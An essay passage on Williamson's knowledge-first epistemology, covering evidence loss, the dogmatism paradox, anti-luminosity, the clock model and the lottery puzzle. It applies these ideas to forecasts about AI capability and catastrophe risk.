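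The simplest case is forgetting. Ana tosses a coin, sees heads, and falls asleep before she can write it down. By morning she has forgotten how it landed. The evidential probability of heads has fallen from 1 to 1/2, and no series of conditionalisations could have brought that about. Someone who knows her habits can profit from this. In the evening he offers her a bet that wins her £1 on heads and loses her £10 on tails, and she accepts because she knows the coin landed heads. In the morning he offers one that loses her £5 on heads and wins her £6 on tails, and she accepts because it looks slightly favourable at probability 1/2. Together the bets lose her £4 however the coin landed. Ana can foresee this in the evening, but refusing the first bet would only give up a certain £1. Williamson concludes that forgetting is unfortunate but not irrational.

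People can also lose evidence without forgetting anything. In Williamson's example, someone sees one red ball and one black ball go into an empty bag. He then draws a ball ten thousand times, putting it back each time, and it is always red. A black ball really did go in, and he knew it at the start, so the run of red is a fluke. But by the end he reasonably suspects that the second ball only looked black in a trick of the light, so he no longer knows that a black ball went in.

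Far fewer draws are enough. Let b be the claim that a black ball went in. With b set aside, his evidence is that he remembers seeing a ball that looked black, in ordinary light, with no sign of anything odd. Suppose that on this evidence the probability that he was mistaken and both balls were red is 1 in 10,000. The probability of drawing red each time is 1/2 if b is true and 1 if both balls are red.

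| Red draws in a row | Probability of the run if a black ball went in | Probability that both balls are red, with b left out of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 9% |
| 13 | 1 in 8,192 | 45% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 99% |

After twenty draws, the probability that no black ball went in is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999/1,048,576), or about 0.99, up from 0.0001 at the start, so nobody could still claim to know that one did.

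The probability of b is therefore 1 while he knows b, and about 1% after twenty red draws. If he had conditionalised his original probabilities on the draws, b would have kept its probability of 1. To get 1%, he has to conditionalise the intrinsic prior on what he knows now, which includes the twenty draws and his memory of a ball that looked black, but not b. This gives the same result as updating yesterday's probabilities when someone only gains knowledge, but the two methods differ when someone loses evidence.

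Another of Williamson's examples shows the same thing with testimony. Someone tosses a coin ten times, and the question is whether it landed the same way each time, which has a probability of 1/512. One witness says that the first six tosses were heads, which raises the probability to 1/16 if we believe him. Another witness then says that the last four were tails. If both are right, the probability is 0. But the first witness then admits that he saw nothing. With only the second witness left, the other six tosses would have to be tails too, so the probability is about 1/64. The second witness's statement therefore counts in favour of the hypothesis, because it raises the probability from the original 1/512. It would seem to count against the hypothesis if we compared 1/64 with 1/16, but the 1/16 rested on a lie.

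The table does not show at which draw knowledge lapses, and Williamson does not offer a threshold. If it lapses at the tenth draw, the probability of b stays at 1 for nine draws and then falls to 0.91 in one step. A change in knowledge explains this fall, just as it explains the sudden rise from 0.9 to 1 when someone realises that the sun is up.

Whether b counts as known matters most for the probabilities of unlikely events. Before the first draw, the probability of twenty reds in a row is about 1 in a million if b is part of the evidence. If b is left out, it is about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that both balls are red. Similarly, most of a small estimate of the probability of catastrophe may come from the possibility that one of the forecaster's firm assumptions is wrong, and counting that assumption as known removes that part of the estimate.

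### The dogmatism paradox

If a person can lose knowledge by looking at more evidence, she may wonder whether she should look. The philosopher Saul Kripke discovered a paradox about this, and Gilbert Harman introduced it to the literature in 1973. Let p be anything that Ana knows.

1. Ana knows p.
2. If p is true, any evidence against p is evidence against a truth, and so is misleading.
3. Ana can work this out, so she knows that any evidence against p is misleading.
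4. A person may disregard evidence that she knows to be misleading.
5. So Ana may disregard any evidence against p that she ever comes across.

The conclusion would allow anyone who knows something to ignore all later evidence against it, yet each step looks harmless. Misleading evidence is just evidence that favours a falsehood. When a fair coin lands heads, that is very slight evidence that the coin is biased towards heads, so it is misleading even though nothing has gone wrong.

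Harman replied that Ana's permission does not last. Today she knows p, so she knows that any evidence against it would be misleading. But once she has acquired such evidence, she may no longer know p, and then she no longer knows that the evidence is misleading. After twenty draws, the man with the bag cannot say, "A black ball went in, so this run is a fluke," because he no longer knows this, even though it is true.

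Roy Sorensen explains why the reasoning fails just when Ana would need it. Suppose she knows that her brother is in Paris. She can infer that if this morning's newspaper has a photograph of him in London, the photograph is a fake. If she then finds the photograph, she should begin to doubt that he is in Paris rather than conclude that it is a fake. She accepted the conditional only because she thought there would be no such photograph, so finding one destroys her reason for accepting it. Sorensen calls the conditional "junk knowledge" because she knows it but cannot use it when its first half turns out to be true.

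Anyone who accepts E=K needs a reply of this kind. Carter and Hawthorne, in *Dogmatism & Inquiry*, use a bag with three balls, two red and one black. A person knows only that each ball is red or black and that there is at least one of each. She draws balls one at a time, putting each back, and each red draw doubles the odds that two of the balls are red. If she starts at even odds and draws twelve reds in a row, the odds are 4,096 to 1, and we can suppose that she now knows that two are red. Then she draws twelve blacks, which bring the odds from the draws alone back to even. If knowledge could never lapse, "two of the balls are red" would still be part of her evidence, with probability 1. For someone who drew the twelve blacks before the twelve reds, its probability would be 1/2. Carter and Hawthorne point out that anyone who accepts E=K but denies that knowledge can lapse is committed to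 this difference. Twelve reds and twelve blacks should support the same conclusion in either order, so E=K needs evidence loss.

### What Harman's reply leaves unexplained

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects that the reply works only when the new evidence is strong enough to destroy the knowledge. After five red draws the man with the bag still knows that a black ball went in. So he knows that the draws are misleading, and by step 4 he may disregard them. But they are some evidence against b, and most people would say that they should make him slightly less confident. She concludes that we must either reject step 4 or accept some dogmatism.

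On E=K, the evidential probability of b is still 1 after five draws. This is less dogmatic than it sounds, because the draws are in K and he is not allowed to discard them. If five more reds follow and he stops knowing b, all ten count in full. Step 4 is true if "disregard" means that the draws make no difference to b for now, and false if it means that he may forget them. Someone who discarded each weak piece of contrary evidence as it arrived would never have enough of it to make her change her mind.

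Lasonen-Aarnio's other objection is harder to answer. If a person's evidence includes p, adding more evidence cannot reduce the probability of p below 1. The probability of p is low only once p is no longer part of her evidence, so the low probability cannot explain why she loses her knowledge. Williamson writes that the new evidence makes it too likely that the man was confused about the colours. But this is likely only if we leave b out of his evidence, and we still need a reason to leave it out.

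Williamson can reply that ordinary people who see ten thousand reds stop believing in the black ball, and so no longer know about it, since on his view knowledge requires belief. But a stubborn man might go on believing in it. His belief is still true, and it still rests on having seen the ball go in. If he still knows, then the evidential probability of b is 1 for him and close to 0 for an open-minded man who saw exactly the same draws. Williamson could say that the stubborn man has unreasonable knowledge, which he gained by seeing the ball and keeps because of a bad disposition. Or Williamson could say that the belief no longer amounts to knowledge, because someone who holds on to beliefs in this way would usually be wrong. Either answer needs an account of knowledge that goes beyond the probability calculus. This does not refute E=K, whose defenders never claimed to define knowledge in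 terms of probability, but it means that a forecaster cannot learn from the formula when to stop relying on something.

### Whether to stop looking

Carter and Hawthorne think that Harman's reply leads to another kind of dogmatism. Suppose that the aim of inquiry is knowledge, and that a person already knows the answer to her only question. More evidence cannot give her that knowledge, but misleading evidence could take it away, so it seems that she must not look. In their example, Stella has read in a timetable that her train leaves from platform 2. By this argument, she must go straight to the platform without glancing at the departures board. In *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism*, Brown sets out the same challenge and rejects a range of replies.

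Carter and Hawthorne keep the principle that inquiry aims only at knowledge. They answer that someone can know something without knowing that she knows it, and that this matters for how well she is doing overall. Stella may know that the train leaves from platform 2 but be unable to tell whether she knows it or merely believes it, so from her point of view checking may still be worthwhile.

Evidential probability makes the problem worse, because checking has no value in a calculation that gives platform 2 a probability of 1. Williamson can reply with his idea that we should judge whole cognitive systems as well as single beliefs. He says a good system is always on the lookout for knowledge that is easy to get, since nobody can predict which facts will be useful. Glancing at a board takes almost no effort, and a person who refused to do it whenever she thought she knew the answer would also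 refuse in the many cases where she was wrong.

### "AI cannot do research-level mathematics"

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a version that Epoch had since corrected, according to the technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

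Suppose that in July 2025 a commentator treated "AI cannot do research-level mathematics" as something he knew. He did not know it then, so he has not lost that knowledge since. If he meant that AI would remain unable to do it for years to come, his claim was false. It was therefore never part of his evidence, and giving it probability 1 was a mistake at the time, even if few people would have corrected him. If he meant that no AI system of July 2025 could solve any research-level problem, he was also wrong, because the best model's score of 5% means that it solved a few.

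He may have known only that the systems of July 2025 failed on most problems of this kind. If so, he can still know it, because Astra's score in 2026 does not change what models could do in 2025. He goes wrong only if he keeps saying "AI cannot do this". In September 2026 that sentence is about different systems, and what he learned in 2025 does not establish it.

The dogmatic argument would have looked attractive to him in the intervening months, but it fails at its first step because he did not know its starting claim, that AI cannot do research-level mathematics. Each time a model scored higher, he could have reasoned from this claim that the problems must have leaked into the training data or the grading must be faulty. Such things do happen to benchmarks, but because he did not know the claim, he did not know that the scores were misleading. Harman's reply is unnecessary here, because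 there was no knowledge to lose.

He should have left the claim out of his evidence and given the leak a probability like any other hypothesis. Suppose that without the claim there was a 5% probability that, by September 2026, some system could solve most problems of this kind, and that a score above 90% had a probability of 0.5 if such a system existed and 0.01 if it did not, through leaks or faulty grading. Given the score, the probability that such a system exists is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0095), or about 72%. If he starts from 0 instead, he stays at 0 whatever the score.

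On Williamson's account, a person can lose knowledge only of something true. Suppose a mathematician knows in September 2026 that Astra solved the problems without having seen the answers. The next month a detailed and convincing but false report claims that the answers had leaked, and she reasonably stops believing that the model solved them unaided. She has lost a true piece of evidence, which she can regain when somebody exposes the error. Her September estimates were correct given what she knew then, whereas the commentator's were wrong from the start.

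An estimate of AI catastrophe can depend on a claim like the commentator's. If he put his p(doom) at 0.1% partly because he took it for granted that AI could not do research, he cannot correct the figure by conditionalising on Astra's score. The probabilities he used give 0 to AI being able to do research, and conditional probabilities are undefined on something with probability 0. He has to recalculate the figure from the intrinsic prior, using what he knows now.

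## Why one cannot always tell what one's evidence is

The commentator who was sure in 2025 that AI could not do research-level mathematics would have listed that claim among his evidence, so he was wrong about what his evidence was. In a simpler example from Williamson, a visitor to a zoo sees a mule painted to look like a zebra. He believes he has seen a zebra, and believes he knows it. He has not seen a zebra, so that proposition is not part of his evidence, but he cannot tell this from where he stands.

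People unsurprisingly overrate their evidence like this, but Williamson argues that a proposition can also be part of a person's evidence when she is in no position to know that it is, however carefully she reflects. On E=K, this means that she can know something without being able to know that she knows it.

### The cold morning

A condition is luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are in it. Someone is "in a position to know" something if they would know it after doing all they could to settle the question. Having hands is not luminous, since a blind and paralysed person may have hands and be unable to find out. Feeling cold seems much more likely to be luminous.

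Williamson's counterexample, from *Knowledge and Its Limits*, is a person who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. Call her Ana. All morning she thinks about nothing except whether she feels cold. Divide the morning into milliseconds, t0, t1, t2 and so on up to tn. If dawn is at six, n is 21.6 million. Ana notices no change in how she feels from one millisecond to the next. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument as four claims that cannot all be true:

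- Start: Ana feels cold at t0.
- End: Ana does not feel cold at tn.
- Luminosity: if Ana feels cold at a given millisecond, she knows at that millisecond that she feels cold.
- Margin: if Ana knows at a given millisecond that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next one.

By Start, Ana feels cold at t0. By Luminosity, she knows at t0 that she does. By Margin, she feels cold at t1. Luminosity then implies that she knows this at t1, and Margin implies that she feels cold at t2. After 21.6 million rounds of this reasoning, we conclude that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts End. Start and End are part of the story, so either Luminosity or Margin must be false. Williamson rejects Luminosity. So at some point in the morning Ana feels cold and does not know it, although she is doing everything she can to find out.

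According to Margin, someone who knows that they feel cold now still feels cold a millisecond later. Applying Margin again requires Luminosity, to get from feeling cold at that later time to knowing that one does. This distinguishes Margin from the similar-looking premise of the paradox of the heap, that taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, which can be applied repeatedly on its own. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, accepts this defence of Margin but adds that a premise can be free of paradox and still be false.

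### Why knowledge needs a margin for error

Williamson derives Margin from the idea that knowledge requires safe belief, meaning belief that could not easily have been false. If Ana thinks of a number and Ben guesses it correctly, Ben doesn't know which number it was, because he could easily have made the same guess when she had another in mind. Now suppose Ana stops feeling cold at some millisecond. Just before, she was confident that she felt cold. Her feelings have hardly changed, so she is still almost as confident, but now wrongly. Williamson concludes that her confidence a millisecond earlier was not reliable enough for knowledge. Knowing something requires a margin for error, meaning that the thing known must also be true in cases too similar to one's own to tell apart.

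In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker points out a gap in the derivation. Safety forbids nearby false beliefs. If Ana stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief, so even her last belief is safe. Berker thinks that feeling and belief may well be tied together like this in a person who has done all she can to decide how she feels. Weatherson describes one way this could happen, in which the brain state that constitutes feeling cold also constitutes the belief that one feels cold, so the two disappear together.

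Srinivasan replies that safety also depends on cases that never happen. Even if Ana stopped believing that she felt cold at the exact moment she stopped feeling cold, her belief was still unsafe if she could easily have carried on believing for one more millisecond with exactly the same feelings. Berker objects that applying replies of this kind over and over leads to a possible person who feels as if she were at the centre of the sun and believes that she feels cold. But Margin needs Srinivasan's claim only for moments when Ana knows that she feels cold. She doesn't know this in a nearby case where her belief is false, so the reply can't be applied again from that case.

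Whether feeling cold is luminous therefore depends on how finely human beliefs track feelings, which Srinivasan treats as an empirical question. E=K does not depend on the answer, because it requires only that knowing is not luminous, and some critics of the cold-morning argument grant this. *Anti-luminosity* rejects the argument about feeling cold but offers its own counterexample to the luminosity of knowing. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, allows that the margin-for-error argument may work against the luminosity of knowledge, but denies that it extends straightforwardly to belief.

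The argument is easier to make for knowledge than for feeling cold, because knowledge depends on the world outside the mind. A brain might be wired so that its owner could not feel cold without believing it. No wiring could do the same for Ana's knowledge that the departures board shows platform 2, because that knowledge depends partly on the board. Suppose she stares at the board from dawn to noon while her eyesight blurs, too gradually for her to tell one moment from the next. At dawn she knows what it shows, and by noon she doesn't. If she knew that she knew whenever she did know, the same four-step contradiction would follow. So at some moment she knows that the board shows platform 2, and has this as evidence, without being in a position to know that she does. This violates what philosophers call the KK principle, that whoever knows something knows that she knows it.

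### The clock

Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, uses a model of a clock to show how improbable it can be, on a person's own evidence, that she knows something she does in fact know. The clock has an unmarked dial and one hand, which can point to any of a large number of evenly spaced positions. A reader looks at it from some distance and cannot tell neighbouring positions apart. If the hand is at position w, she knows only that it is within m positions of w. The prior gives every position the same probability.

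Let m be 1 and let the hand be at position 40. The reader knows that it is between 39 and 41, so her evidence leaves open 39, 40 and 41. If the hand were at 39, she could not rule out 38, and if it were at 41, she could not rule out 42. She therefore knows that the hand is between 39 and 41 only if it is at 40, and the probability of that on her evidence is 1/3.

In general her evidence leaves open 2m + 1 positions, and she has this knowledge at only one of them, so the probability that she has it is 1/(2m+1). For m = 10, the reader knows that the hand is between 30 and 50, but the probability on her own evidence that she knows this is 1/21, or under 5%. Williamson calls this "very improbable knowing". A dial with more and finer positions makes m larger, and the probability approaches zero as m grows.

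Looser claims do better. The table gives the figures for a reader with m = 10 and the hand at 40, who knows all four claims.

| Claim about the hand | Positions at which she would know it | Probability, on her evidence, that she knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Between 30 and 50 | 40 only | 4.8% |
| Between 28 and 52 | 38 to 42 | 24% |
| Between 25 and 55 | 35 to 45 | 52% |
| Between 20 and 60 | 30 to 50 | 100% |

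She is in a position to know that she knows the last claim, but only because it is twice as loose as the most precise claim she can know. Most of what people know about ordinary matters is similarly loose, which may be why the KK principle seems obvious.

Raising the standard for knowledge strengthens the effect. The reader then knows less, so m is larger and 1/(2m+1) is smaller, until she learns nothing from looking at the clock. Separating evidence from knowledge doesn't remove the effect either. If her evidence leaves open all the positions within some other distance m* of the true one, the probability becomes 1/(2m*+1). Williamson also lets the reader be unsure how good her eyesight is. If, on her evidence, her margin is equally likely to be narrower or wider than it really is, the probability that she has her most exact knowledge is still at most 1/2, and often far lower. The model assumes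 that the reader draws every logical consequence of what she knows, which no human does, but the effect comes from her limited eyesight, and reasoning less well would not improve that.

Defenders of the KK principle have to reject some part of this. The blog post *Luminosity Everywhere* argues that whether a belief is knowledge depends on whether the method that produced it could easily have produced it when it was false, and that Williamson's argument then fails both for feeling cold and for KK. For the clock, this would require a method that led someone reading the clock to believe "I know that it is between 30 and 50" when the hand is at 40, but not when it is at 39 or 41. It is hard to see how she could have such a method, since she cannot tell those positions apart.

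In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief, whoever believes something also believes that she knows it. This axiom has some appeal, since "it's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds like taking back the first half. It implies that the reader who believes that the hand is between 30 and 50 also believes that she knows it, although the probability that she does is 4.8%. Williamson drops the axiom. In a version of the clock that includes beliefs, his reader believes the narrow claim without believing that she knows it. He describes this as "self-conscious modesty", since she believes only what she knows. Someone who keeps the axiom could answer that the reader does not really believe the narrow claim, only that the hand is between 20 and 60. But if knowledge requires belief, this wider claim is then the most exact thing she knows. Her margin is now 20 instead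 of 10, and the probability that she knows the most exact thing she does know falls to 1/41, or about 2.4%.

### The rule that breaks

In the example of the two coins in a drawer, the probability that Ana had picked the two-headed coin was 1/2 before the toss. Heads, which had a probability of 3/4, would raise it to 2/3, and tails would lower it to 0. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2. This fits the usual rule, which philosophers call reflection, that a person's present probability should equal the expected value of her future one.

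The rule can fail for someone who cannot tell what her evidence is. An engineer is about to test a control system, and on what she knows it is as likely to be sound as unsound. In the good case the system is sound, and the test lets her know this. In the bad case it is unsound, the test goes wrong without her noticing, and she learns nothing. The evidential probability that the system is sound will be 1 in the good case. In the bad case it will still be 0.5, because her evidence then leaves both cases open. The expected later value is

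0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

although the present value is 0.5. Should she then move to 0.75 straight away? She should not. Of a hundred systems like this one, about fifty will be sound. After the tests, those fifty will have a probability of 1 and the other fifty a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.75, and there are still only fifty sound systems.

In the bad case, the engineer has learned nothing but cannot tell that she has learned nothing. If she could, she would reason that a sound system would have let her know it was sound, and conclude that this one was unsound. The later values would then be 1 and 0, and their average 0.5. She cannot settle the matter by checking whether "the system is sound" is among the things she knows, because people cannot list everything they know. Williamson describes a creature that searches its memory for a fact and waits for a signal that it has found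 it. As long as no signal comes, the creature doesn't yet know that the fact is missing. The engineer's case is worse, because she will probably believe that the system is sound and think that her search has succeeded.

His clock can produce the same pair of cases. Suppose the reader knows that the hand appears to be at 20. If it really is at 20, she knows that it is within five positions of 20. If it is at 30, she knows only that it is within fifteen positions of 20. She can therefore rule out the mistaken case when she is in the accurate one, but she can't rule out the accurate case when she is in the mistaken one. An appendix to Williamson's paper gives the general condition for a closely related principle, that the probability of h, given that its evidential probability is c, is c. With finitely many possibilities, each with nonzero prior probability, the principle holds only if they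 divide into separate groups and a person's evidence always leaves open exactly the members of the group she is in. Heads and tails divide in this way, but the good and bad cases don't, because the evidence in the bad case leaves both open and the evidence in the good case leaves open only the good case.

The figure of 0.75 is an extreme illustration. If the good case has prior probability g, the expected later value exceeds g by g × (1 − g), which is greatest when g is 0.5. At 0.5 the test misleads the engineer half the time, so it is doubtful that she would know that the system was sound even in the good case. She resembles the woman who doesn't know that it is snowing because she has taken a drug that makes hallucination as likely as not. It is much more plausible that the engineer knows if undetected failures are rare. With g at 0.99, the expected later value is 0.9999, so the rule fails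 by less than one percentage point.

Bernhard Salow, whom Williamson names as a dissenter, finds even the possibility objectionable. In "The externalist's guide to fishing for compliments" (2018) he argues that nobody can set up an inquiry that she expects to favour the answer she wants, and that this supports the view that people always have access to what their evidence is. The engineer's test is such an inquiry, since it can be expected to make the system look sounder than she now has reason to think it is. If Salow is right, her case is impossible. In an earlier paper, "Elusive Externalism" (2017), he accepts that there are counterexamples to the view that we always have access to what we ought to believe, but holds that they are "elusive", in that rational people cannot suspect themselves of being one. The clock is hard to reconcile with this, because its reader can work out that, wherever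 the hand points, she knows it to be in some interval without knowing that she knows it.

Williamson could reply to the worry about biased inquiry that the engineer's test is a poor one, and that she should look for a test whose failures she would notice. That seems the right advice, but giving it means conceding that E=K does not itself count the predictable rise as a mistake. A laboratory that wanted reassurance could choose tests that would let it know that a system was safe, if it was, but give no sign when they had missed a danger. On E=K, the resulting probabilities would correctly reflect the laboratory's evidence each time. The fault would lie in how it gathered that evidence, as it did with the man who read only the job applications he wanted to like.

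### Predictable updating about AI risk

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked on AI risk for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses the rule of expected values to criticise how people change their minds about AI. He noticed that when a laboratory releases a better model, many people who had not been worried try it and become much more worried. He argues that if they expected models to improve, they should have been worried already.

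His example was written when GPT-6 was still hypothetical. Suppose someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her p(doom) now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But while the model is still far off, the prospect doesn't feel real, so she may guess that she would be at only 20% if it turned out scary smart, which makes her current p(doom) 18%. When the model arrives and frightens her, she jumps to 50%. Someone could profit from this inconsistency by getting her to agree now that, if the model is scary smart, she will sell them a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in the event of doom. She would agree because she expects the ticket to be worth only $20 to her by then, but it will be worth $50 to her.

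Carlsmith includes himself in the criticism. He had put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability of sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65%, which implies a risk of about 8% if they arrive. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he was actually facing such systems.

He does not deny that people can sometimes predict the direction in which they will change their minds. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will raise her confidence to 100%, balanced by a 1% chance that it will lower it to 0. Carlsmith's example of a river, which he owes to the researcher Katja Grace, works the same way. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her probability of dying is 8%. If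 there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. She is therefore 80% sure that in a mile her probability of dying will have risen to 10%, and 20% sure that it will have dropped to 0, which averages 8%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely and probably survivable can likewise expect to become a little more worried as it approaches.

The rule does limit how strongly she can expect to become much more worried. A probability cannot fall below 0, so if hers had more than a 50% chance of doubling, its expected value would exceed its present value. In general, it can have at most a 1/x chance of growing x-fold. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 1% must therefore think she has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

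These results follow from the probability calculus if the person conditionalises on what she learns, keeps what she already knew, and her possible evidence divides the possibilities into separate groups, as heads and tails do. Ana broke the second condition when she forgot how the coin had landed, and the engineer breaks the third. Carlsmith adds the condition that her later judgment deserves her trust. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that on the plane she will think a crash much more likely, but that is no reason to raise her estimate now.

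The conditions hold well enough in the pattern that Carlsmith describes. People who use a new model can generally tell whether it is more capable than the last one, and they don't forget what they knew before. Suppose a sceptic's p(doom) has risen after each of the last five releases, though all were roughly as impressive as she had expected. She should not excuse the rise by saying that she couldn't tell what her evidence was. That excuse would require an engineer's case in reverse, where she would learn of a danger if there were one but would not notice that she had found nothing if there were none. If she put the danger at 10% beforehand, the expected value of her later probability would then be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. This is an exception to Carlsmith's rule, but ordinary model releases don't look like it. More likely, her original figure was too low or her current one is too high.

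Where the exception does apply, Carlsmith's remedy of changing one's estimate in advance is wrong, for the same reason that the engineer should not move to 0.75 before the test. His argument also concerns credences, and a person whose credences never drift in a predictable direction can still hold one that her evidence does not support.

### Uncertainty about one's own p(doom)

We can adapt the clock example to catastrophe. The hand shows how far AI systems have come, and doom will follow if it is now at any position from 21 to 40. Nobody doubts this. With m equal to 1 and the hand at 20, a forecaster who looks at it knows only that it is at 19, 20 or 21, so her evidential probability of doom is 1/3. But she cannot tell which of the three positions the hand is at, and her evidence would have been different at each.

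| Position of the hand | What the forecaster would know | Evidential probability of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Between 18 and 20 | 0 |
| 20 | Between 19 and 21 | 1/3 |
| 21 | Between 20 and 22 | 2/3 |

On her evidence, then, her evidential p(doom) is equally likely to be 0, 1/3 or 2/3. She can do the arithmetic without error and still not know which figure is right. If someone told her the figure, she could not simply adopt it, because she could then work out where the hand is. A figure of 2/3 would mean that the hand is at 21 and doom is certain, while 1/3 would mean that it is at 20 and there will be no doom.

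Real forecasters face a less tidy version of this problem whenever their estimate depends on something they think they know. The analyst with the laboratory's report put the probability of a catastrophic attack at 0.1% because she took it as fact that the model had refused all 500 requests. If the report is genuine and she knows what is in it, 0.1% is the right figure for her. If it is a forgery, her evidence supports about 0.59%, but the document would look the same to her. She cannot tell which figure her evidence supports, but she can report both and name the claim that decides between them. This is more useful than just saying that her estimate is uncertain, because it gives other people something to check.

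Williamson argues that other accounts of evidence also leave a person sometimes unable to tell what her evidence is. Many readers will still want a kind of evidence that she can always identify, and some will object that a probability she may be unable to work out can't guide her. But if her evidence were the truths she is currently introspecting, she would have to know exactly which truths those were, and Williamson finds his own inner life harder to observe than his surroundings. Similarly, a forecaster who based her p(doom) only on how the arguments strike her would have to be sure how strongly each one strikes her, and it is hard to say whether an argument moved her from 8% to 10% or to 12%.

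Reporting a range does not fully remove the uncertainty. The forecaster at position 20 thinks her evidential p(doom) is equally likely to be 0, 1/3 or 2/3. But she cannot rule out that she is at position 19, where her evidence would leave open positions 18, 19 and 20. She would then give a probability of 2/3 to a p(doom) of 0 and 1/3 to a p(doom) of 1/3, and she would rule out a p(doom) of 2/3.

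## Lottery tickets, small risks and knowledge from statistics

The forecaster watching the clock could not tell what her evidence was because she could not see the hand clearly. A forecaster with perfect eyesight can have similar trouble with statistical claims, because she can know exactly how probable a claim is and still be unsure whether it belongs in K_S.

### The lottery puzzle

Ana holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets. The organisers have drawn the winner but not announced it. The probability that her ticket lost is 0.999999. Suppose it did lose, and she believes so because of the odds. Many philosophers judge that she still doesn't know it. That evening she reads in the newspaper that her football team won 2–1, and most people would say that she now knows the score. But if the paper gets one score in 10,000 wrong, her belief about the match was a hundred times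 more likely to be false than her belief about the ticket.

"This ticket lost" is a lottery proposition, a claim that is very probable on statistical grounds alone but that nobody seems to know on those grounds. A minimum probability for knowledge can't explain the difference between Ana's two beliefs, because her belief about the ticket meets any minimum that her belief about the score meets.

On E=K, if Ana knows the score, its evidential probability is 1, while the probability that her ticket lost stays at 0.999999, even though the score started out less probable. Ana stands in the same relation to every ticket, so if she could know from the odds that hers lost, she could know the same about each of the other losing tickets. Her evidence would then rule out 999,999 tickets and give the actual winner a probability of 1, although nobody has told her anything about the draw. Williamson therefore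 needs an account of knowledge on which Ana can know the score from the newspaper but cannot know from the odds that her ticket lost.

### Why the odds do not seem to be enough

A third case helps compare the explanations. Someone has tossed a fair coin 1,000 times in another room, and Ana believes that it didn't land heads every time. The probability that she is wrong is 1 in 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. Schulz (2021), in *One or Two Puzzles about Knowledge, Probability and Conditionals*, points out that some philosophers find it plain that she knows, while many would treat the coin exactly like the lottery ticket.

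John Hawthorne's *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004) approaches the puzzle through what people are willing to assert and infer. Telling a ticket holder "Your ticket lost" because of the odds sounds wrong, but "It almost certainly lost" sounds fine. That is what we should expect if people may assert only what they know, and Ana doesn't know that her ticket lost. But Ana would say she knows that she won't be able to afford a house by the sea next year, which implies that she won't win a large lottery prize before then. If competent deduction from what she knows gives her more knowledge, she can know that too. So we have to give up much everyday knowledge of the future, accept that people can know lottery propositions, or deny that deduction always extends knowledge.

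The newspaper case passes Hawthorne's test of assertion, since "They won 2–1" is a fine thing to say. It does less well on the test of deduction, because Ana can infer from the score that this report isn't one of the paper's mistakes, and that looks like a lottery proposition in a lottery with 10,000 tickets. The coin case has the same problem, because all heads is one of 2^1000 equally probable sequences, and any reason Ana has to rule it out would apply equally to each of the others.

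Williamson's explanation uses safe belief. If the machine that drew the tickets had run for a moment longer, Ana's ticket might have won, and she would still have believed that it lost. So she could easily have been wrong, however improbable that was. The newspaper could not easily have printed the wrong result if a reporter watched the match and an editor checked the score. On this explanation, selling more tickets doesn't bring a ticket holder nearer to knowing that she lost, because, as *Three conceptions of risk* points out, each possible win is as close to what actually happened in a large lottery as in a small one.

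For the coin, the verdict depends on how we measure closeness. If about half the tosses landed heads, about 500 would have had to land differently for all of them to be heads, so that outcome sounds remote. But the tosses were independent and each could easily have landed the other way, so it may also count as close. *Safety, Skepticism, and Lotteries* (2012) argues that any version of safety strong enough to explain our judgment about the lottery also leads to scepticism, and *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) denies that closeness has any advantage over probability here. The worry is reasonable, because without an independent way to say which cases are close, we may be tempted to decide first whether Ana knows and then call the cases close or remote to match.

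Martin Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* offers a different test, which is whether an error would need explaining. In his example, a man's computer picks its background colour at random, with a one in a million chance of red and otherwise blue. He switches it on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about this, walks in and sees a blue screen. Bruce is more likely to be wrong than the owner, since people sometimes misperceive colours. Yet Bruce may say that the screen is blue, while the owner should say only that it very probably is. If Bruce is wrong, something must explain his error, such as a hallucination or a coloured light shining on the screen. If the owner is wrong, there may be nothing to explain, because a random choice will sometimes produce red.

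Smith calls the relation that Bruce's evidence has to his belief normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if the most normal situations in which the evidence is true and the claim is false are less normal than the most normal situations in which both are true. Normality here depends on what needs explaining, not on how often something happens. Tim may normally be home by six even if roadworks have delayed him every day this month, because a late arrival needs an explanation and an arrival by six doesn't.

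On this test the odds don't support the claim that Ana's ticket lost, but the newspaper does support the score, since a wrong score would have to be explained by a misprint or a careless reporter. Likewise, if Ana knows that the coin is fair, 1,000 heads need no more explanation than any other particular sequence, so she isn't even justified in believing that it landed tails at least once. This is hard to accept, but Smith's distinction between believing a claim and regarding it as extremely probable makes it easier, because Ana may still be as confident as the odds allow. Some of our resistance may also come from the thought that after 1,000 heads nobody would still believe the coin was fair.

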